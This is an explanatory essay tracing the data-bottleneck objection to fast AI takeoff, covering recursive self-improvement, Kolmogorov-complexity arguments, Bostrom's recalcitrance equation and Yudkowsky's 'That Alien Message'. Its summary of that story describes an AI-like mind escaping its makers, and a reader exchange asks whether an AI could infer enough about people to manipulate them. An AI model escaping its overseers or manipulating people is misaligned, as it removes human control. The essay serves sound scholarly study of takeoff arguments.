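# The data-bottleneck objection to fast AI takeoff, from the 2000s to 2026

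## What is the data-bottleneck objection, and what does it object to?

The data-bottleneck objection is an argument against the view that artificial intelligence, once it reaches roughly human ability, could improve itself very quickly. Its proponents argue that a mind becomes more capable largely by learning about the world, so the supply of informative data limits its progress however fast it thinks. Critics of fast takeoff have made this argument since the 2000s, first on mailing lists and blogs and more recently in papers and policy essays.

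The data-bottleneck objection is directed at the prospect of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far more capable within days, months or a very few years. Writers differ on the time scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reserved "fast" for minutes to days and called a takeoff over months or years "moderate". Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, recalls that in the typical older scenario, a small team's system went from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months, using very little computing power. The supposed cause is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

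### From Good's machine to "FOOM"

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early form of the argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he predicted an "explosion" once people could put a machine to work on designing a better machine. Later writers quote his 1965 version, in which he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is such an activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

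The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, laid the argument out in steps, each of which holds only if no disaster or deliberate ban intervenes:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that there will be superintelligence, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

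Good's reasoning supports the last step, but it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail. Chalmers imagines a 10% gain in intelligence that yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so that the total gain never exceeds about 21%. The thesis also assumes that intelligence alone supplies design ability. Proponents of the data objection deny this, because a designer also needs facts.

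Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, made the feedback loop central to his argument. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he compared an AI that rewrites its own algorithms to an investor who reinvests the interest from a bond, turning steady growth into compound growth. He expected such a loop either to peter out or to "go FOOM", and thought a smooth course between the two was unlikely. The post was part of a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

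Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later made the loop more exact by comparing the returns on reinvested thinking to a number from nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron releases. Below 1, a chain reaction dies away. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, the number was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky meant the comparison as an illustration, not as evidence about minds. It shows that a critic has to identify something that lowers the return on each round of self-improvement far enough, and a shortage of data is one candidate.

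### Where a data limit enters Bostrom's equation

Bostrom put the whole question into one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes from an online reading group on the book, treats the equation as true by definition, so a shortage of data could not refute it. A shortage can only change how large recalcitrance is and whether it grows.

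The second possibility matters more than the first. If I is intelligence, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance, then dI/dt = O/R. Suppose also that the system does its own research, so that O equals I (in units per year). If R stays at 1, intelligence doubles about every eight months. If scarce data raise R to 1.5 and hold it there, each doubling takes a little over a year, which is still an explosion, though a slower one. But if R rises with intelligence, say as R = 1 + I, growth never exceeds one unit a year, so there is no explosion.

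In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom, Benthall (2017) generalized this last case and gave a reason to expect it. Much of intelligence is prediction, and a system can predict better by computing more accurately, computing faster, starting from better assumptions or using better data. Better data reveal more about the process that produced them, so a larger sample may not be better if it is biased. A machine cannot collect such data purely by working on itself, and the difficulty of collecting them depends on its surroundings. Benthall therefore listed the recalcitrance of data as "unknown" and conceded that the argument was not decisive. Bostrom had leaned the other way on knowledge that people have already written down, since a machine able to read could absorb the internet quickly (readers of his book call this a content overhang). Neither position yields a takeoff speed. Bostrom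 gave no units for intelligence, effort or resistance, as Benthall pointed out, so nobody can calculate a date from the equation.

### Data, computing power and algorithms

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values. Developers set these values by training the network, which takes three inputs: data (the examples or experience the network learns from), computing power (chips and the time they run), and algorithms (the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts its values).

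Training a language model begins with pretraining. The developer splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these improve its predictions.

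In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model generates its own experience. It attempts a task, a scoring rule rewards or penalises the result, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. When an automatic check can tell whether a result is correct, as with a mathematical answer or a piece of code, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from the company DeepMind, mastered chess in four hours of training by playing against itself. Computing power could replace records of human games only because the rules of chess determine who has won.

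Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, contrasts a teenager, who learns to drive in something like 20 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which needed many orders of magnitude more practice. The comparison leaves out the teenager's years of seeing and moving before the first lesson. Critics of a fast takeoff still cite the gap as a measure of how much data machines need, while believers cite the human case as proof that a better algorithm exists.

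Better algorithms and better data are hard to tell apart in practice. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, raises the possibility that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. If so, anyone who projects past algorithmic gains into the future is also assuming, perhaps without noticing, that data will keep improving. This matters for the software intelligence explosion, a scenario in which better algorithms and training methods accelerate AI progress while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, addresses a related objection, that research needs experiments and experiments need chips. This limit on computing power would remain even with unlimited data.

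Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) divides "more data" into quantity, quality and coverage. Quantity is how much data there is of a kind the developer already has, such as encyclopaedia articles. Quality is the level of skill the data show. A model can learn more from an expert's worked solution to a hard problem than from a beginner's attempt at it. Coverage is which skills and facts appear in the data at all. A company with the entire public web may have almost no data on how to run the machines in a particular factory, and another trillion tokens of web text would not help.

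### Four claims under one name

One comment thread shows how easily the objection shifts from one claim to another. In December 2008 a reader called luzr complained, under *Hard Takeoff*, that Yudkowsky seemed to expect an AI to "just sit down in the cellar and think". Another reader answered that an AI could use the internet. luzr agreed, but replied that this "would get it only to preexisting knowledge" and that the machine would still have to test its hypotheses, citing the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. A third reader had meanwhile defended Yudkowsky by arguing that people greatly overestimate how many observations an effective AI would need. Within a few comments, the thread had raised separate questions about whether an AI would be cut off from outside information, whether it would need to run experiments, and how much it could infer from limited data, and answering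 one of these would not settle the others.

The closed-machine claim is that a system that receives nothing from outside cannot gain information, however often it rewrites itself. The claim no longer applies once the system is connected to a network.

The few-observations claim is that a machine with only a little data could learn only a limited amount from it, however well it reasons, because many different explanations fit the same few facts. In Bostrom's terms, applying more optimization power to the same small sample soon stops producing gains.

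The experiment claim is that thinking faster doesn't shorten the calendar time experiments take, because processes such as cell division and metal corrosion run at their own pace. The reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 6* attribute a broad form of this claim to the writer Kevin Kelly, that slower processes would soon hold back any speed-up in thought. Some people who expect rapid progress accept part of this. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, agrees that experiments that must run one after another will cause delays. Transformer's own example is a 60-year wait to learn which medicines slow ageing.

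The stock claim is the most recent in its present form, since it presupposes training methods that use trillions of tokens of text. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue argues mainly from quantity, estimating that there are only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text and calling the internet a one-time subsidy. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues instead from coverage, saying that automated AI research would not quickly produce superhuman ability in other fields because that ability depends on deploying AI in the world and collecting data there. *Long form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* applies the claim to AI 2027, a forecast in which superhuman programmers soon lead to superintelligence.

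Because the claims differ, so do the observations that would support or undermine them.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed machine | Sealed systems stop improving, however much computing power they spend | A sealed system acquires a skill that its builders neither had nor gave it examples of |
| Few observations | Better algorithms leave the data needed for a given skill roughly unchanged | New learners reach the same skill from far fewer examples, or find a correct general law from a handful |
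| Experiment | In fields with abundant AI reasoning, confirmed discoveries still arrive at the old pace | AI draws new results from old records or simulations, and later measurements confirm them |
| Stock | Progress slows as human data run short, and neither repeated nor machine-made data restore it | Models keep improving on a stock of human data that has stopped growing |

Some of these tests are more conclusive than others. In its strictest form, the closed-machine claim is a mathematical claim about information, so an experiment can show only whether the limit matters for anything that people call intelligence. Evidence on the stock claim can mislead because a shortage of chips and a shortage of text produce the same flattening curve. The informative cases are those in which computing power kept growing and the data did not.

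### How to score a prediction

Scoring a claim fairly requires the author's original wording, its date, the test that wording implies, and the outcome. The same rule has to apply to believers in a fast takeoff and to their critics.

Chalmers lists several dated predictions, including Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. No such machine existed by then, so Good was wrong about the timing, but that doesn't settle what would happen after one arrived.

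Predictions without numbers are harder to test. In a comment on *Hard Takeoff*, a reader named Phil objected that someone who cannot calculate the course of a takeoff is not justified in ruling out a slow one. Yudkowsky replied that an astronomer may be unable to predict exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go but can still say how small a window it must pass through to hit the Earth. His answer is reasonable, and it means his prediction can be tested. If AI does much of the work of improving AI for years, and progress neither stalls nor becomes too fast for human institutions to keep up, Yudkowsky was wrong.

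Other claims are too vague to test and should be recorded as "vague" rather than "correct so far". Transformer gives the critics' estimate of the delay as "maybe five years, maybe 20, maybe longer", which no date could contradict. Shmi, a commenter on lukeprog's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011), made the same criticism of the other side, arguing that a forecast that spans decades and names no milestones amounts to a wild guess. Another commenter responded by naming some milestones, including a program that learns chess from being placed in front of the game without being told the rules. In 2013, Yudkowsky similarly asked each side to state which assumptions the historical record would prove false.

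Milestones are especially important because many of these forecasts describe what will happen once AI matches human researchers, so nobody can score them before then. Their premises about how much data a learner needs, or where the data will come from, can often be tested much earlier. Each forecast also has to be judged by its own time scale. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in three years, that would be a fast takeoff in the broad sense, but it would still count against anyone who had forecast days.

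## Can a machine make itself smarter without information from outside?

In June 2008 Matt Mahoney, a data compression specialist, posted *Is there a model for RSI?* to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence (Mahoney 2008). He asked whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a system improves its own ability to improve. The model had to be a simulated world whose agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out genetic algorithms, where random variants compete under a scoring rule that someone else wrote, and any simulation that gives the agents outside information on how to improve.

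Mahoney listed arguments on both sides, and two of those against have been made repeatedly since. The complexity argument is that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity than its own. The testing argument is that an agent able to build or recognise a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.

As a counterargument, Mahoney pointed out that evolution used only about 10 million bits of genetic information to produce brains that can learn about a billion bits, so people might be able to understand their own code. The same figures also support the data objection because, if they are right, about 99% of what an adult knows comes from somewhere other than the genes.

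### The machine that counts its copies

The algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a short program can print them. The shortest program that reproduces a record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record itself, so the record's complexity is about a million bits.

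A week into the thread Peter de Blanc showed that the complexity argument, as Mahoney had worded it, is false. The counterexample survives in a reply by Thomas McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, and it runs as follows:

1. Machine 1 outputs a copy of itself, except that the model number in the copy's memory is 2. That copy outputs a machine with the number 3, and so on without end, so all the machines differ.
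2. Let K be the complexity of machine 1. There are fewer than 2^(K+1) programs of at most K bits, so only finitely many machines have a complexity of K or less.
3. The line of descendants is infinite, so some descendant must exceed K. Call the first such descendant machine N.
4. Machine N − 1 has a complexity of at most K, and it outputs machine N, which has more.

The gain is tiny, however. Anyone who has machine 1 can specify the nth machine by stating n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. After a million copies, that is about 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text. After 10^80 copies, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, it would be about 266 bits.

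McCabe stated the theorem correctly. The complexity of a program's output cannot exceed the complexity of the program plus that of its input, give or take a small constant. A closed machine has no input, so Mahoney was nearly right about complexity. McCabe thought this hardly mattered for AI, because a billion PCs have roughly the same complexity as one PC but can do vastly more, and because any real-world device receives enormously complex input anyway.

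That September, Mahoney posted a draft paper that formally defined recursive self-improvement. *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, summarises the definition. A goal is a function G that gives every output a numerical score, and a program has that goal if more running time never lowers its score and eventually raises it. Roughly, one program improves on another if both have the goal and it scores higher in the same running time. A program is recursively self-improving if it outputs a better program, which outputs a better one still, and so on for ever. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n, for the same reason that de Blanc's machine is limited. Anyone can rebuild the nth program by running the first and stopping after n rounds, so the only added information is the number n.

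Mahoney replaced the definition within a week. A reader had objected that a program and its data are interchangeable, and Mahoney agreed that the paper failed to distinguish self-improvement from any program that does better when it runs for longer. *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) records the exchange. Mahoney's new, informal definition was that self-improvement uses no external information that was not available at the start. Books on how to write books would count, but human education and machine learning would not. A system trained on web text would therefore not be an example of RSI, and a proof that RSI is impossible would not apply to it.

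### Complexity and ability

Yampolskiy took the log n result to suggest that self-improving software could gain very little knowledge in practice. This inference assumes that knowledge, or intelligence, grows with Kolmogorov complexity. Yudkowsky had already argued against that assumption in *Complexity and Intelligence* in November 2008.

Yudkowsky accepted that a closed system with no source of true randomness cannot raise its complexity, leaving aside gains the size of de Blanc's counter. But complexity in this sense is a poor measure of what a mind knows or can do. If the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, the complexity of the whole universe is 500 bits, while that of the Earth alone is far higher, because a program that prints only the Earth must also specify where to find it. An artificial evolution could run through 10^44 organisms and print the winner, which would be no more complex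 than the rules of the process that produced it. Adding random bits to a mind raises its complexity but teaches it nothing.

A more careful form of the complexity argument starts from the halting problem, which is telling whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this for all programs, and a solver that is right about every program up to a certain size must itself have roughly that much complexity. The argument concludes that a mind has to take in complexity from outside before it can solve harder problems. Yudkowsky called this a non sequitur. The theorem limits what a solver of a given complexity can do, but nearly all solvers fall far below that limit, so raising it need not improve them. Information from outside would not obviously help either, because even if a light in the sky flashed the right answers, only a mind that had been built to trust that light could use them.

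To show how much is possible within this limit, Yudkowsky imagined a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves, spreads, does science for trillions of years and trades ideas between galaxies. The civilisation would still have a complexity of 400 bits, but its mathematics would be far more advanced than ours, and it would have developed all of it without information from outside. Yudkowsky conceded only that a mind without senses could not exceed such a civilisation. Such a mind could not, for example, work out the longest time a 100-state Turing machine can run before halting.

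The example refutes the claim that a closed machine cannot become more capable. It is much weaker as support for a fast takeoff, because the simulation needs unlimited memory and time. Yudkowsky allowed that a mind running on a laptop might face tighter limits. He also conceded that looking at the real stars is good for finding out where in the universe you are. Later critics could have used this concession, because even a very large simulation does not supply that information.

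### Recognising something smarter

Yampolskiy presents the testing argument, which does not depend on complexity, as a proof by contradiction. If a program cannot solve some problem but then rewrites itself so that it can, the rewriting was part of how it reached the solution. The original program could therefore solve the problem, contradicting the assumption. Yudkowsky compared this reasoning to the idea that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. The proof works only if "can solve" means "would solve eventually, by whatever route", a definition under which a newborn who will later learn calculus can already do it.

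Within the week, Mahoney (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, proposed a better answer, using tests that are hard to pass but easy to mark. Finding the two 1,000-digit prime factors of a number is extremely hard, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. A program can also check proofs, and the rules of chess determine who has won. An agent could therefore play chess against a randomly altered copy of itself, with the loser deleted. After many rounds the survivor should play very well, though no agent ever had to understand a better player than itself.

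Mahoney then raised three objections. The altered copy might cheat. Chess might one day be solved, leaving nothing to improve. And nobody had proved that any of these problems is hard, so choosing hard ones might take as much intelligence as solving them. The last objection means endless improvement can't be guaranteed, but a particular program can still get better, as DeepMind's self-play systems later did in much the way Mahoney had sketched.

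More recent evidence supports a modest form of the testing argument. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals that systems use to decide whether a change is an improvement. Formal proof checkers ranked highest and a model's unaided judgment of its own work ranked lowest. The higher a signal ranked, the more improvement researchers had demonstrated with it. Earlier work cited in the survey found that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without external feedback and sometimes make their answers worse.

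A proof checker is external to the model whose proofs it checks, but it contains no new information about the world. A model with access to one can keep improving at mathematics without any further input. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) draw this distinction clearly in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, although they state in the subtitle that the singularity is not near. They show that if a developer trains a new model only to imitate the old one's output, the new model can at best be an exact copy. Improvement requires a standard that the model doesn't set for itself, which rules, running code or measurements can provide, though only measurements add new facts about the world.

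### The "bootstrap fallacy"

Mahoney's question was an old one in AI research. The computer scientist John Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, traced it to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to program a child's mind and then educate it. Attempts to build such a learner had failed for half a century. Two programs by Douglas Lenat, AM and Eurisko, came closest but then stopped making progress. Many researchers concluded that the idea of an endlessly self-improving machine was wrong in principle, and called it the bootstrap fallacy.

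Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, illustrates the pattern with a program that makes other programs faster and is applied to its own code. The first pass might bring a 20% gain and the next 3%, and after a few more passes nothing changes.

Hall asked whether this is true of all learning programs or only of the ones people had built. There might be a threshold, which Hall called universality, above which a program can improve itself without limit. The mathematician John von Neumann had suggested that machines that build machines have a similar critical size, below which each generation is worse than the last and above which the process can become explosive.

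Hall cited animals as evidence against universality, since they all learn but none learns without limit. There is also a theoretical argument that every learner has to favour some explanations over others, and the more strongly it does so, the faster it learns and the fewer things it can learn. As evidence for universality, Hall cited evolution, which by the same reasoning should have stalled at single cells, and the gap between people and chimpanzees, which have nearly the same genes.

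Hall eventually concluded from the example of science that universality is possible. A single scientist has limited memory and a limited lifespan, but the scientific community seems to have no upper bound on what it can learn. If people can build one machine of human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. Hall also speculated that the average person falls just short of the threshold, so a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might only get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 might take off.

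This is a good answer to the bootstrap fallacy, but it doesn't show that a machine cut off from outside information could make itself smarter. Scientists get new information from telescopes and laboratories, and the paradigm shifts that impressed Hall mostly followed observations that the old theory could not explain. Hall's examples of speed also rely on outside information. A machine running a thousand times faster than a person could read an average book in a second or take a college course in ten minutes, but in both cases it would be learning what people had already found out.

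The threshold remains a hypothesis. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) revives von Neumann's idea for today's systems, after observing that most autonomous self-improvement loops level off quickly. It proposes that a model can sustain its own improvement only if it can form and use a sufficiently complete description of itself. There is no agreed measure of a model's complexity in this sense, so nobody can yet say how far any system is from the threshold.

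### Benthall's predictor

Benthall reached a version of the closed-machine claim in 2017 without using Kolmogorov complexity. In this version, a mind is a predictor that follows Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability the agent gives a hypothesis H before it sees the data D. P(D|H) is the probability of the data if H is true, and P(D) is the average of that probability over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. P(H|D) is the probability the agent gives H after seeing the data.

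For example, an agent might know that a coin is either fair or biased to land heads three times in four, and at first consider the two equally likely. It then sees three heads followed by a tail. A fair coin gives that sequence with probability 16/256 and the biased coin with probability 27/256, so the agent should now be 27/43, or about 63%, sure that the coin is biased. A better computer would let the agent calculate this figure sooner, but the agent would need to see more tosses to become 90% sure.

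Benthall generalised from ceilings of this kind. Once an agent applies the rule perfectly, it cannot become more accurate at applying it, and its hardware limits its speed. It can rationally change its prior only by learning from data, because the prior is by definition what it believed beforehand. Self-modification therefore reaches a limit, after which the agent can improve only through hardware and data.

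A ceiling on accuracy slows only systems that are already near it, and Benthall did not estimate how far below perfect accuracy real systems operate. Many widely used statistical methods only approximate Bayes' rule, as Benthall noted, so the room for improvement could be large. The premise about priors is true of the abstract agent but less so of software, because a program's starting assumptions are part of its design. Its programmers, or the program itself, can study old data again and replace those assumptions with better ones.

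More fundamentally, the model also leaves out what an agent can learn by thinking. An ideal Bayesian agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so if it is given the axioms of arithmetic, it is immediately certain of every theorem that follows from them. Real minds have to work these consequences out, and much of what they gain by thinking comes from doing so. Benthall's conclusion is sound for an agent learning about a coin, but we can infer little from it about an agent trying to write a faster algorithm.

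### The argument returns in 2023

In 2023 the Twitter user @atroyn restated the complexity argument, apparently as a new idea. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, quotes most of it. @atroyn defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world, and argues that a program that predicts more of the world must express more of the world's complexity. A more intelligent successor would therefore have a higher Kolmogorov complexity than its parent. @atroyn concludes that no program can output such a successor, so recursive self-improvement is impossible.

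Unlike Mahoney in 2008, @atroyn tried to prove that intelligence requires complexity, arguing that if a shorter program could predict equally well, the original would not have been the shortest program at that level of intelligence. This confuses the shortest program that predicts as well as the original with the shortest program that behaves exactly as it does, mistakes included. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the second. A much shorter program may make better predictions by behaving differently. One commenter imagined a program that stores a hundred measurements of a ball thrown on the Moon and draws straight lines between them. A program with the formula for a parabola would be simpler and more accurate. The rebuttal made the same point about reasoning in general: an ideal reasoner may be quite short, while a bad one can be arbitrarily complex because specifying all its errors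 takes many bits.

The commenters did find a case in which @atroyn is right. If a program is already the shortest one that reaches its level of accuracy, anything more accurate must be longer. But the first AI that people write is very unlikely to be that compact. Another commenter cited a theorem that only a highly complex program can eventually learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. So complexity and general predictive power are linked, but at an extreme that has little bearing on the next version of an ordinary program.

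Several replies also pointed out that Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for running time. A self-play program can beat a good player after 10^20 games but not after one, yet its complexity is almost the same at both points, because a few characters of code specify the number of games.

### What a limited learner gains from computing

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) turned that complaint about running time into a theory. Standard information theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing by playing itself, since the rules of chess and the training program are both short. They argue that this paradox arises because the standard theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the result from the rules at once, so it would learn nothing new by running the program.

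Their definition gives the observer a time limit T. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within that limit, and choose the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits still needed to record the data given the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the structure this observer can learn from the data. The second is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures the part that looks random to the observer.

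Under these definitions, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. The string contains only k bits of information for an observer with unlimited time, but Finzi and colleagues proved that it contains nearly n for an observer with a realistic time limit. The extra bits are useless for learning because they are noise, with almost no epiplexity.

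For useful structure the evidence is experimental. The team used cellular automata, rows of on-off cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran 64-cell rows for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the last row from the first, on 100 million tokens for each rule:

| Rule | What the model did | What the computation had produced |
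|---|---|---|
| 15 | Learned to predict it almost at once | Little information of any kind |
| 30 | Made no progress | Randomness without learnable structure |
| 54 | Kept improving as computing power grew | A mixture of randomness and structure |

The three generating programs are almost the same length and took the same amount of computing to run. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows similarly simple rules, suggests why a learner with limited computing power can find more in the data than the programmer put there. An observer without the time to simulate every step can still predict a good deal by learning to recognise "gliders" and other recurring shapes, how they move and what happens when they collide, none of which is written in the rules.

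The mathematics is less advanced than the experiments. Finzi and colleagues proved that data with growing epiplexity exist, but they could guarantee only logarithmic growth, far less than they see in natural data. They consider it likely that a short program can generate structure far larger than itself, but they have not proved it. Epiplexity also measures how much a model learns, not how useful that knowledge is for any particular task. A closed machine could therefore learn a great deal about rule 54 without getting better at anything else.

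### What is left for facts about the world

Zenil and colleagues explain how both sides can be right. Someone hides a single 1 in a list of n zeros. The full list determines the position completely, but a reader who has time to check only the first b entries learns, on average,

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b) bits.

Checking half of a list of 1,024 entries yields 5.5 of the 10 bits, and checking the whole list yields all 10. More computing makes more of the list usable without changing the list. Zenil and colleagues distinguish this from new measurement, which changes the evidence.

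For evidence that stays fixed, there is a limit that no cleverness can evade. Let M be some mechanism in the world, D the observations a machine has, B its background knowledge and Y anything it computes from them. Then the data-processing inequality holds:

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B)

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one variable contains about another. However many successors the machine designs, none of them can contain more information about M than D and B together contain. For example, if someone tosses a coin out of sight, no successor can deduce how it landed.

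Mathematics escapes this limit because theorems follow from the axioms whatever the world is like. A machine that has the axioms lacks only the computing time and skill to find a proof. Improving software is partly similar, since a sealed machine can run a new sorting method and the old one to find out which is faster. But whether a drug is safe, or how the equipment in a certain factory behaves, depends on facts the sealed machine may not have.

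A learner could still need only a little outside information to stay on course. In a simple model from Zenil and colleagues, each generation mixes the previous model's output with a share of real data. If that share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, it shrinks towards zero, but so does the initial error, which falls to 1% after 99 rounds. If the share shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its initial value. Chen and colleagues attribute to Zenil the stronger claim that self-training needs either a stream of outside signal that never dwindles away or the explicit construction and testing of models. The revised version of Zenil's paper drops the requirement that the share of real data stay above some minimum. Nobody has measured the smallest supply of outside information that would sustain improvement in a real system, and Chen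 and colleagues list this first among the field's open problems.

The data-processing inequality also doesn't specify how large its right-hand side, I(M; D, B), is. If a machine starts with only its code, this quantity is little more than what its programmers knew and wrote in. It could be very high for a machine that has read a large library, and it would include conclusions that no human reader has yet drawn from those books.

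## How much can be inferred from a few observations?

In his May 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky argued that people learn far less from a given set of observations than is possible.

The story is set on an Earth where the average person would score 140 on our IQ tests and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One star each second begins to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, and people read the changes as a binary message. The message stops after about six weeks and 4,194,304 bits. The bits form a grid, and after years of work two theories survive, one that the grid is a flat view of objects in a five-dimensional space and the other that it encodes a cellular automaton. To check that they haven't merely fitted their theories to the data, the researchers show gifted students the first 32 rows and test the students' models on the other 224.

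Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory, because they fit small movements of the objects. The third grid shows how the movements change and forces a major revision, and the fifth looks almost exactly as predicted. The grids turn out to be frames of a video from slow, not very intelligent aliens who are running the Earth as a simulation. The humans stand for an AI and the aliens for its makers. Once the aliens start talking to them, the humans take three alien days to escape, which is half a billion years in human time.

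Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein used sensory data very inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would, by the third frame, have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", since Newton's might rank higher, but the superintelligence would be actively considering it.

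### What one bit can rule out

Yudkowsky accepted that finite data limit what anyone can deduce, and he stated the limit: one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that every hypothesis firmly predicts either a 1 or a 0, and that those predicting a 1 hold a share p of the probability. A 1 arrives with probability p and eliminates 1 − p. A 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. The average loss is

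p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is never more than 1/2 and reaches 1/2 only when the hypotheses split evenly. A lucky bit can do better. If p is 1/1,000, a 1 eliminates 99.9% of the probability, but the average over both outcomes is only 0.2%.

Singling out one of 2^20 equally likely hypotheses, about a million, takes 20 bits if each bit rules out half of those that remain. A less efficient learner that rules out only a quarter with each bit would need 49. A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains 7,372,800 bits. Much of that is redundant, but compressing the frame by a factor of 100 would still leave over 73,000 bits, so the raw number of bits is not an obstacle.

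The real constraint is whether the bits have anything to do with the question. Yudkowsky noted that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation. Most cases lie between full relevance and none. Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at even odds, and each bit matches the right answer 51% of the time. Each bit then supplies

1 + 0.51 × log₂ 0.51 + 0.49 × log₂ 0.49 ≈ 0.0003 bits

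of information about the answer, so it takes at least 3,500 of them to supply one full bit. A single frame has room for that many, provided the errors in different pixels are independent. If one gust of wind distorts them all in the same way, extra pixels don't help.

### What a mind needs beforehand

Several readers objected in 2008 that the story's humans had far more information than the grids provided. A commenter called Caledonian argued that Einstein's mind could work only because it had been receiving data from a rich world since birth. Caledonian wrote that Einstein would go mad and die if someone uploaded him to a fast computer and showed him one frame every decade. Another reader pointed out that the humans could make sense of the aliens' physics because they could compare it with their own.

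The partial answer in Yudkowsky's essay is that mathematicians often invent a structure long before anyone needs it. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein used it. This explains how a mind could have the right theory on its list, but not how it became able to do mathematics. Caledonian's objection is therefore strong against a machine that starts with no knowledge, but weak against one that has already read a large library.

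In another exchange under the story, a reader called Nick doubted that an AI could work out human psychology from a video of a falling rock, because many alien species might have made the same video. Another reader, Marcello, listed what the AI might learn from it: the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the construction of the camera, and the fact that the camera's makers see in three colours. Nick replied that these facts would narrow the possibilities somewhat but still fit a wide range of psychologies, so the AI would not know how to manipulate anyone. Nick's argument is stronger, because Marcello's items are mostly facts about physics and equipment, and few of them bear on what the camera's owners want.

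### The falling apple

A computational physicist's 2023 post, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, tests a stronger version of Yudkowsky's apple claim. In this version, three frames of the falling apple would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the machine's list of hypotheses, and one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly likely.

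The physicist grants that much can be learned from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the marks near its centre shift further than those near its edge, some disappear on one side, and new ones appear on the other. This suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame can show acceleration. After that, each new frame quickly becomes less informative, and the 21st frame of a steady fall adds almost nothing to the first 20.

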